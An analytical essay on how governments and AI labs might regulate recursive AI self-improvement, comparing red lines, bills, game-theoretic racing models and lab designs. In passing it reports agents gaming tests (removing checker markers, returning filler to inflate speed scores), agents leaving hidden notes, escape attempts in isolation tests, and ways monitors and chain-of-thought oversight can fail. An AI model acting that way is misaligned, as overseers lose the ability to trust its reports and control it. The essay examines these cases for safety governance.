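In 2024, scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, and agreed on a list of red lines. Under the resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, an AI must not "be able to" copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater capability. It does not prohibit weak recursion, because people at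 every leading company still approve and help with each step.

Because the Beijing red line contains the words "be able to", an AI that could copy itself would break the rule even if it never did so. Developers must therefore deny an AI the access it would need to copy itself. This makes the red line partly a rule on architecture, in the sense of how developers organise a system and its powers.

The ban on fully autonomous self-improvement that Bengio called for in September 2026 has a similar scope. BOL News reports that he wants to stop AI systems from independently developing more capable successors if this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that this is not happening yet, so the ban would not interrupt their current work.

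Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced a bill the same month. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he wants at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. If the final text requires both abilities, the ban would not cover a system that improves itself without human input but keeps a fixed objective.

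### Proposals that could reach weak recursion

The Future of Life Institute goes further. In his statement of 28 September, Brakel called on countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He credited the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel did not define the term, but if fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet, an immediate limit could apply only to weak recursion. He also did not say how strict the limit should be or who decides when the research is finished.

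Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days targets weak recursion more precisely. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, it would bar only substantially more capable models from work on future models, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably.

The 1,224 signatories of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, all employees of frontier AI companies, want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter would not forbid anything yet. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it prepares for future coordination and does not call for a slower pace now. Governments could later use the tools to slow weak recursion, because "automated AI development" is broad enough to include it.

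Brakel was responding to a statement by heads of state and government that does not mention self-improvement. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders call for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the 22 signatories.

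The leaders insist that AI remain under human direction, which would rule out strong recursion if anyone enforced it. But testing before deployment may come too late to catch self-improvement, because a company can use a model in its own laboratory to build a successor months before it sells either of them.

### Who has proposed rules on architecture

Far fewer people have proposed laws about what kind of AI companies may build. Limits on autonomy come closest. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines against behaviour such as breaking into computer systems and unauthorised self-replication. Khanna's bill would make it a crime for developers to disable kill switches, logging or containment systems. A company could follow all these rules and still build an agent that pursues goals for months, as long as the agent stayed within the red lines and its kill switch worked.

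A law could also limit reinforcement learning or require AI systems to reason in a form that people can read. Neither idea appears in the statements above or in the news accounts of the bills. Bengio's rule against training on consequences is precise, but he offers it as a requirement for his own design.

Governments have funded that design. According to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million in September, several times what it had raised from philanthropists by the spring. The funding makes a safer design more likely to exist, but doesn't oblige any company to use it.

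Other lawmakers would regulate what an AI can do, regardless of its architecture or how it was developed. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban AI able to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency had set safety rules. A British bill covered in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat or bypass human authorities and would restrict its "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone develop it.

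Banning the outcome that people fear makes sense, but inspectors can only test a capability once the system exists, so prevention would depend mostly on the pause and the controls on precursors. Whoever sets those controls would have to decide whether an automated researcher or a long-running agent counts as a precursor, and would therefore still have to choose between regulating the process and regulating the architecture.

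### An engineer asks for faster code

Automated coding shows how hard it is to separate self-improvement from ordinary engineering. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make the training code for the next model 10 per cent faster. The agent rewrites 3,000 lines and the tests pass. The engineer reads a summary and approves the change, and the company trains its next model with the new code.

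Bengio's ban would allow this, because a person chose the aim and could have rejected the result. The Beijing red line probably would too, though it is unclear whether reading a summary counts as assistance. Amodei's proposal would make permission depend on the agent's age: a model that finished training last week would not be allowed to do the job, but its predecessor would. Brakel's demand cannot be applied to this case without a definition.

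A limit on autonomy might let the agent edit the code but not start the training run. A requirement that the agent's reasoning be readable would allow the change if a reviewer could understand why the agent made it. A limit on reinforcement learning would not apply to the request, but it might have stopped the company from training such a capable agent.

If the engineer has to approve 200 changes a day instead of five, the time for each in an eight-hour day falls from 96 minutes to less than two and a half. The company still complies with a ban on fully autonomous improvement because a person approves every change, but in practice the engineer no longer directs the work.

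A better rule would test whether reviewers catch faulty changes before approving them. Inspectors could plant 50 faulty changes among the real ones. If the reviewers caught 45, their approval would be some evidence that a change was sound, but if they caught only five, the company would have to slow down or hire more reviewers. The test is limited because inspectors can only plant faults they understand.

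A rule based only on whether an AI does the work would also cover harmless projects. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could in its environment. It did so from one high-level prompt, then tried various improvements when he asked for a better version. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so the Beijing red line would exempt this project. But a company often learns how capable a model is only after training it, so regulators would need something they can measure beforehand, such as the amount of computing power.

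### Four tests for a rule

A good rule makes clear what is allowed, lets outsiders check compliance, is hard to evade and does little damage if it targets the wrong danger. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has yet enforced any of these rules by law.

| Rule | Clear line? | Can outsiders check it? | Easy to evade? | Damage if it targets the wrong danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on strong recursion | Clear in extreme cases, vague once approval is routine | Only with access to staff and logs | Yes, by keeping a person who approves everything | Small |
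| Waiting period for new models | Fairly clear | Yes, from inside the company | Somewhat, by relabelling the work | A few months' delay, or more if an agency extends it |
| Broad limit on weak recursion | Poor, as it could cover most software work | With difficulty | Somewhat, by using AI unofficially | Large, as safety research loses help |
| Limit on agents' autonomy | Fairly clear, as a list of permissions | Yes, partly by trying forbidden actions | Somewhat, by linking short tasks | Moderate, as products become slower |
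| Limit on reinforcement learning | Clear as a method, vague as an effect | Only with training records | Yes, if the law names only the method | Large, as developers also lose a safety tool |
| Readable reasoning | Vague, as readers differ | Yes, by sampling | Yes, if the text does not reflect the real cause | Moderate, as it excludes some designs |

Outsiders can check little at present because of the gaps in reporting that Sarma and colleagues found. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware verification, which could support an agreement including China and the United States by letting each side check the other's AI computing. Such checks might reveal a large training run, but chips do the same arithmetic whether a person or an AI wrote the code. They therefore suit a limit on the size or number of training runs better than a ban on AI directing them.

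IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. Countries could then make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. Requiring this proof is better than waiting for an inspector to find a violation, but the proof could be poor. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that companies would find hard to game. He also reports that the evaluators now working inside AI companies do not get an employee's full access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

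A waiting period is easier to verify than most rules on self-improvement, since the evaluators need only the date when a model finished training and a log of who used it for what. Its weak point is any exemption based on the purpose of the work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic exempts safety work from its own 14-day wait. The exemption lets useful research continue, but Ball concedes that such research can also make models more capable, so a company could gain a lot by labeling its work as safety research. A company might also train a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last, so that none counts as substantially more capable. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait.

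Rules on architecture have loopholes too. If a law banned reinforcement learning on tasks in the world, a company could still have a model attempt 1,000 such tasks, keep the 50 successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. The engineers could call this imitation, but it would strengthen whatever worked, including successful cheating. A law written like Bengio's requirement would close the loophole, because it would cover any training that depends on consequences. It would also forbid the way companies now train nearly all their agents, and probably the training on human approval that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests.

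A time limit on agents has a similar problem, since 24 one-hour tasks can add up to a day-long one if agents pass notes between them. Inspectors would have to check how long each agent runs and what it can leave for others. The message boards at OpenAI show that agents can find ways to leave notes in places nobody intended for them.

A rule that names a technique might also exclude safer designs. LeCun's planner compares predicted states of the world and doesn't have to write out its reasoning, so a law requiring a readable chain of thought could ban it even though its objectives can be inspected. Lawmakers would do better to require that outsiders can find out why a system acted, and let developers choose the method.

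A ban on strong recursion and limits on what agents may do without permission both seem worthwhile even if it is unclear where the danger lies. A rule that addresses the wrong danger does fairly little harm, provided nobody treats these measures as sufficient.

### Conitzer's two-player game

Companies may break even a clear rule if they expect their rivals to break it. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories accept that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by taking the harmful action whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither took it.

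Some people at the FAR.AI event disputed that this describes self-improvement, so Conitzer worked it out. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. It also causes expected damage of r to both players, and if both start, the damage adds up to 2r each. A player's own payoffs are then:

| | Rival starts | Rival does not start |
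|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Player does not start | −r | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r. If r is 1/4, both players start and get 1/2 each, which is better than the zero they would get if both held back. If r is 3/4, both still start but get −1/2 each, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is 3/2, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so neither has a reason to start. The dilemma therefore exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer says most people at the event would have put r well above 3/2.

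He then supposes that starting self-improvement twice is no riskier than starting it once, perhaps because it either always ends in disaster or never does. If r is 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the rival does. A player who holds back gets −3/2 if the rival starts and zero if the rival also holds back. There are now two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither player can improve on by changing alone. In one, both players start, and in the other, both hold back. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

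Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if living there alone. If one lights candles anyway, the other is no safer for going without. He suggests that habit could lead them into this situation if candles used to be tiny and harmless but only huge ones are now sold. AI companies may likewise keep developing AI because everyone always has.

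### What the numbers imply for enforcement

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. Suppose starting is worth $100 billion to a company, and the second company to start adds half as much damage as the first. The table gives one company's payoff in billions of dollars, which is zero if neither starts.

| Damage to each company if one starts | Both start | Only this company starts | Only the rival starts | Kind of game |
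|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | −40 | Both start and are better off |
| 80 | −20 | 20 | −80 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 150 | −125 | −50 | −150 | Stag Hunt |
| 250 | −275 | −150 | −250 | Neither starts |

With these assumptions, the Prisoner's Dilemma covers damage from about 67 to 100, and the Stag Hunt covers 100 to 200.

The two games need different kinds of enforcement. If the damage is $80 billion, a company that breaks an agreement while its rival keeps it gains $20 billion. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $80 billion to deter the company. If the damage is $150 billion, the company loses $50 billion by breaking the agreement, so no fine is necessary. It will hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Inspections would then work mainly by reassuring each company that the other is keeping the agreement.

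Companies may also disagree about the damage. A company that expects damage of 40 will start regardless of what its rival does. A rival that expects 150 would prefer that both hold back, but once the first company starts, the rival expects to lose 125 if it joins in and 150 if it stays out, so it joins in. One optimistic company can thus draw in a worried one, which is a good reason for a rule that binds everyone.

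Real companies also have more than two options. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model until January, which neither starts full self-improvement nor gives it up. Conitzer acknowledges that there may be no single button to press, but says people could create a sharp decision by clearly defining a red line. A clear line is especially useful in the Stag Hunt, because each side has to know what the other has promised.

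### Would a safer design create the same dilemma?

Suppose the two companies choose between selling an agent that earns $100 billion and a safer predictor that earns $70 billion. One agent on the market causes each company expected damage of $80 billion, and a second adds $40 billion. If customers stay with their present supplier, each company does better with the predictor whatever its rival sells. The damage is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, but there is no dilemma here because choosing the safer product costs a company only $30 billion instead of $100 billion.

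But customers may not stay. If only one company sells an agent, it might take much of its rival's business and earn 160, leaving the rival with 10.

| | Both sell agents | Only this company sells an agent | Only the rival sells an agent | Both sell predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers stay | −20 | 20 | −10 | 70 |
| Customers switch | −20 | 80 | −70 | 70 |

When customers switch, the companies are again in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better selling an agent whatever its rival sells, so both end up with −20 when they could have had 70. Companies' spending on agents suggests they expect customers to switch. A guardrail that checks an agent's actions should be easier to adopt than a complete replacement for the agent, because the company gives up less of what its customers are paying for.

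Rivals could easily check an agreement to sell only predictors, because anyone who buys the product can see whether it acts by itself. They would find it much harder to see what a company uses in its own laboratory. A company could sell only predictors and still use agents to build the next one.

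## What the dispute means for how AI systems are built

Companies largely decide for themselves how to use AI in their own laboratories, so their engineers already face the choices in this dispute. Suppose a company wants a new method to train its next model to the same ability with a fifth less computing power. It could give the job of developing that method to one agent, divide it among several services, or have people do it with advice from a predictor.

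### One task, three designs

A single agent would receive the target and a budget of chips. It would propose methods, write the code, run the trials, choose the tests that show whether the new model is worse, and start the full training run.

In a design with separate services, one service would propose training methods, another would use them to train small models, and a third would score the results on tests written by people. An approval service would check each top-scoring method against a fixed list of requirements, which might include staying within budget and not lowering honesty scores. People would then decide whether to start the full training run.

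Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could help human researchers make faster progress, including on AI safety. A researcher might describe a method and ask the predictor how likely it is to reach the target and how likely it is to make the model deceptive. People, rather than the predictor, would write the code, run the trials and choose the method.

| | One agent runs the loop | Separate services | Predictor advises researchers |
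|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | People set the target; the agent sets every smaller aim | People set the target and each service's task | People, at every step |
| Who judges success? | The agent | The testing and approval services, by standards people wrote; people approve the full run | People, from measured results |
| What may the AI change? | Training code, data, tests and its own tools | Only the training code | Nothing |
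| Where can a flaw pass to the next model? | At any step; one blind spot can affect the method, the tests and the approval | Through a poor test, or a blind spot that several services share | Through a wrong forecast that people trust, or through their own mistakes |
| Cost in speed or capability | Little, unless a hidden flaw forces the company to start again | Some time at each handover, and any method that needs changes outside the permitted code | Most of the help AI could give with coding and running trials |

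Keeping people in charge slows the company much less when its experiments take a long time. Suppose each trial has to wait for the result of the last one. If a trial takes a day, the agent completes 84 in twelve weeks, services that need two hours for handovers between trials complete 77, and researchers who need three days to prepare each trial complete 21. If a trial takes ten days, the agent and the services complete eight each and the researchers complete six.

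People could still use the predictor's advice to build a more powerful agent. That agent wouldn't be honest just because the predictor was, so a company that fears agents has to think about what it builds with the predictor's help as well as the predictor itself.

### An evaluator out of the system's reach

An AI system that proposes new methods should not be able to alter the tests used to choose among them. The company can run the tests on separate machines and deny the system permission to edit the tests. It also has to protect the evidence the tests rely on, since an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment got a perfect score by removing the markers its checker used. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that nothing can edit them afterwards.

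The weakness is that an agent can fool an evaluator without altering it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists ways AI agents cheated while doing machine-learning research. One agent, asked to make a language model answer requests faster, returned meaningless filler during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 word-pieces a second.

Another AI can look for such tricks, but it will miss many of them. Li and colleagues gave several models 169 transcripts that contained cheating, with a median of 264 commands and only one cheating command each. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many cheats it found with how many of its accusations were correct. In 128 of the transcripts, the researchers had inserted the cheat artificially, partly because agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it.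 The score is thus evidence that cheats are hard to find, not that they are common. (It also suggests that forbidding cheating in plain words is worth the trouble.)

A fixed evaluator also goes out of date. Once every candidate gets full marks, the test no longer separates a good method from a better one. Somebody then has to write a harder test, and whoever writes it decides what the loop improves.

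### Limits on what may change

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, December 2025) distinguishes five things that a self-improving system might alter: its weights, training data, objective, network architecture and code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that learns from its own output changes its data too, and a model that scores its own answers also changes its objective. In full recursive self-improvement, the system can change all five.

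Each of these freedoms brings its own problems. Weston and Foerster warn that models trained on their own output can drift from human reasoning. If a model scores itself, somebody has to check that its judgments are reliable, and if it rewrites its own code, people must be able to interpret the changes. For the task above, a company might let the agents change only the training code, keeping the objective, the tests and the agents' permissions fixed.

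A permitted change can have the same effect as a forbidden one. Suppose an AI may filter the training data for the next model but may not change the objective. In 50 of the 1,000 examples, a model admits that it could not finish a task. A filter that keeps only finished tasks shortens training but also removes all 50, so the next model gets no examples of admitting failure, even though the objective is unchanged.

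The company can repair such damage more easily if it knows where each model's output went. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants training systems to make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that staff can remove its influence. Such tracing addresses the inherited flaws that worry Anthropic, but only after somebody notices that the model is misaligned.

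### Reasoning that people can read

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. Training can easily destroy that advantage. If an automatic grader penalises every admission of cheating, the model may get more reward by cheating without admitting it. OpenAI therefore recommends that automatic graders not see the chain of thought at all.

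Even without that pressure, the written reasoning may leave out what produced the action. OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was already harder to monitor.

There is also far too much for people to read. The median transcript that Li and colleagues used is more than a million characters long and would take a person about twelve hours to read at 250 words a minute. In practice, other models will do most of the reading, and they will miss some of the cheats.

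### Approval that rests on understanding

People can keep the power to approve changes long after they have stopped doing the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on how developers built the model of the same name, uses 769 task records from 56 participants. It finds that agents often proposed methods and made revisions, while people still made most of the final decisions. The participants judged that about a third of the completed tasks would have been infeasible without AI.

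That third need not be alarming. People can often check work they could not have done, as when a mathematician follows a proof that someone else found. But a new training method is harder to check, because its worst effects may not appear in any test. A company could find out whether reviewers understand a change by asking them to predict its effects before they see the results, such as how much faster training will be and whether the model will still stop when told to. If reviewers keep guessing wrong, the company should not rely on them as the only safeguard.

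Applied strictly, this requirement would block much ordinary research, since engineers often adopt methods that work without being able to fully explain why. It would also become more restrictive as AI improves. Conitzer doubts that people could stay involved if self-improvement accelerated sharply, even with an AI trying to help them.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, share part of this worry. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, and they propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. If people cannot keep up, requiring them to approve only what they understand is much the same as limiting capability.

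### Improving people and AI together

Weston and Foerster, both at Meta, want human understanding to grow along with AI. They define self-improvement as people building the first system and then leaving it to improve itself. In what they call co-improvement, people keep doing the research with the AI, and both get better at it.

They think co-improvement would be faster because people and AI are good at different things. Earlier advances in AI often combined new data with new methods, and researchers found them only after many dead ends, so a good research partner could save a lot of time. They also think it would be safer because people could steer the work at each step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard to human needs.

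AI companies made models better at coding by concentrating on that skill. Weston and Foerster want the companies to do the same for research collaboration, by testing and training models on skills such as choosing problems and designing experiments with people.

Weston and several colleagues at Meta tried part of this in *Aligning Autoresearch*, published in October 2026. They asked an agent to write sets of ten research tasks and revise them over ten rounds. The tasks had to be valid but hard, so a set was considered better if the models that attempted it scored lower.

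One set tested whether a model could tell if a scientist's reply had dealt with a reviewer's criticism. When people described the aim in one sentence, Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, scored 83 on the resulting set. When people wrote detailed instructions and chose the source material, it scored 66. On another set, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it scored 91 and 84 respectively.

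Claude scored 98 on tasks the agent wrote with no human direction. That score is a weak basis for comparison because it comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject. The benefit of detailed instructions is also hard to isolate, because people supplied better sources along with them.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the value of human advice. After five rounds in which the agent's tasks had barely become harder, the researchers split the run in two. One copy continued alone, and the other received three instructions on how to build the tasks. The agent's own model scored 88 on the best set from the copy that worked alone and 64 on the best set from the copy that received instructions. This is one split run on ten tasks, but the agent, the subject and the sources were the same for both copies.

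The same model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged whether the tasks were valid, so it could have missed the same mistake at every step. The lower scores of outside models provide some check on the tasks' difficulty. Li and colleagues also used simulated people during reinforcement learning to train agents to work better with people. This is cheaper than hiring thousands of researchers, but the agents learn to suit simulated people, who may not behave like real ones.

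Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, and they hope that people will have guided it well by then. This is a plan for reaching that point more safely, but it leaves open a large question for those who see self-improvement as the danger, which is what would keep people involved once the AI no longer needed them.

### Safety cases before training continues

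A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer has to show that the system is safe before going ahead, and a lack of known problems is not enough.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard for these cases to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

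For the training task above, the case would need evidence that the method does not reward cheating, that the agents cannot leave their test environment, and that monitors would notice if they tried. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone other than the case's author looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, training pauses automatically.

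By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and said that its new requirements were slowing its model releases. It also trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. These measures are a sensible response to the message boards of May and July.

Outsiders now examine parts of the argument. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims over four months:

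1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If the reasoning behind subversion cannot be detected, a clean record in internal use is much weaker evidence that no model has attempted it. thezvi welcomes the scheme but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

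thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that all of OpenAI's guidelines together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about relying on a list of risks. Conitzer gives a reason to share that worry: leading models have recently failed in ways that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. A company can hardly argue against a failure it has not thought of. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a company needs a separate argument before it lets the finished model work on a successor.

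OpenAI's later proposal would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each capability level, with monitoring as the focus at the first level. It would set the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the other tests missed them too, a self-improvement loop that mainly improved reasoning could make a model far more capable without triggering a review.

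### What the safer choices cost

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Monitoring half of a company's use of its models would raise the total by 10 per cent, a modest increase for a chance to stop an attack in progress. OpenAI also reported significant costs and delays from making its research environments more secure, but much of that cost is a one-time expense for a company that has neglected security.

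Human direction may slow AI-run research less than people fear. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a project to improve the ranking of search results. People working alone spent about a month on a gain of 0.118 per cent. An AI that proposed and ran experiments under a scientist's direction then added 0.083 per cent in about a week, or 70 per cent of the earlier gain in roughly a quarter of the time. However, the AI used more computing power and started from what people had already built. The project also compared people working with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much faster an AI might have been without direction.

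The benefit of giving an agent the whole self-improvement loop is uncertain too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes recent self-improving systems as promising in coding and other fields, but says it is unclear how well their loops can make frontier AI research more efficient. The hyperagents experiment showed no clear gain from letting a system edit its own improvement procedure.

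None of these figures compares the three designs. To compare them, a company would have to give each the same chips and the same three months, then measure the savings in training and the flaws in the resulting models. LawZero's work with small models should help show how much less capable an honest predictor is, but it won't show how much slower a laboratory becomes when people do all the engineering.

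### Choices that suit one view or both

Some of these choices make sense whether the danger lies in self-improvement or in the architecture. An evaluator out of the system's reach makes it harder for flaws to accumulate over generations and stops an agent from rewriting the standard it has to meet. Protected records, narrow permissions and a safety case that can stop a training run also help in both cases, as does readable reasoning for as long as models produce it.

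Requiring people to understand every change is mainly a precaution against self-improvement. People who fear self-improvement would keep the requirement even if limited AI services did all the work, because many small changes can add up to something nobody understands. Drexler would require much less supervision of basic research.

Other design choices make sense mainly if the architecture is the danger. In that case, replacing an agent with a predictor, or no longer rewarding a system for the consequences of its answers, would be worthwhile even if people improved the system slowly and by hand. Either change would do little to reassure someone who worries only about the pace of improvement if the new system sped up research just as much. Dividing the self-improvement loop into separate services also limits what any one agent can do, but it addresses the danger of self-improvement only if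 people keep control of the tests and have time to exercise that control.

Giving one agent control of the whole self-improvement loop looks bad on both views. The agent would help build its successor while controlling the tests, the data and the decision to start training, so people would have few ways left to catch a mistake.
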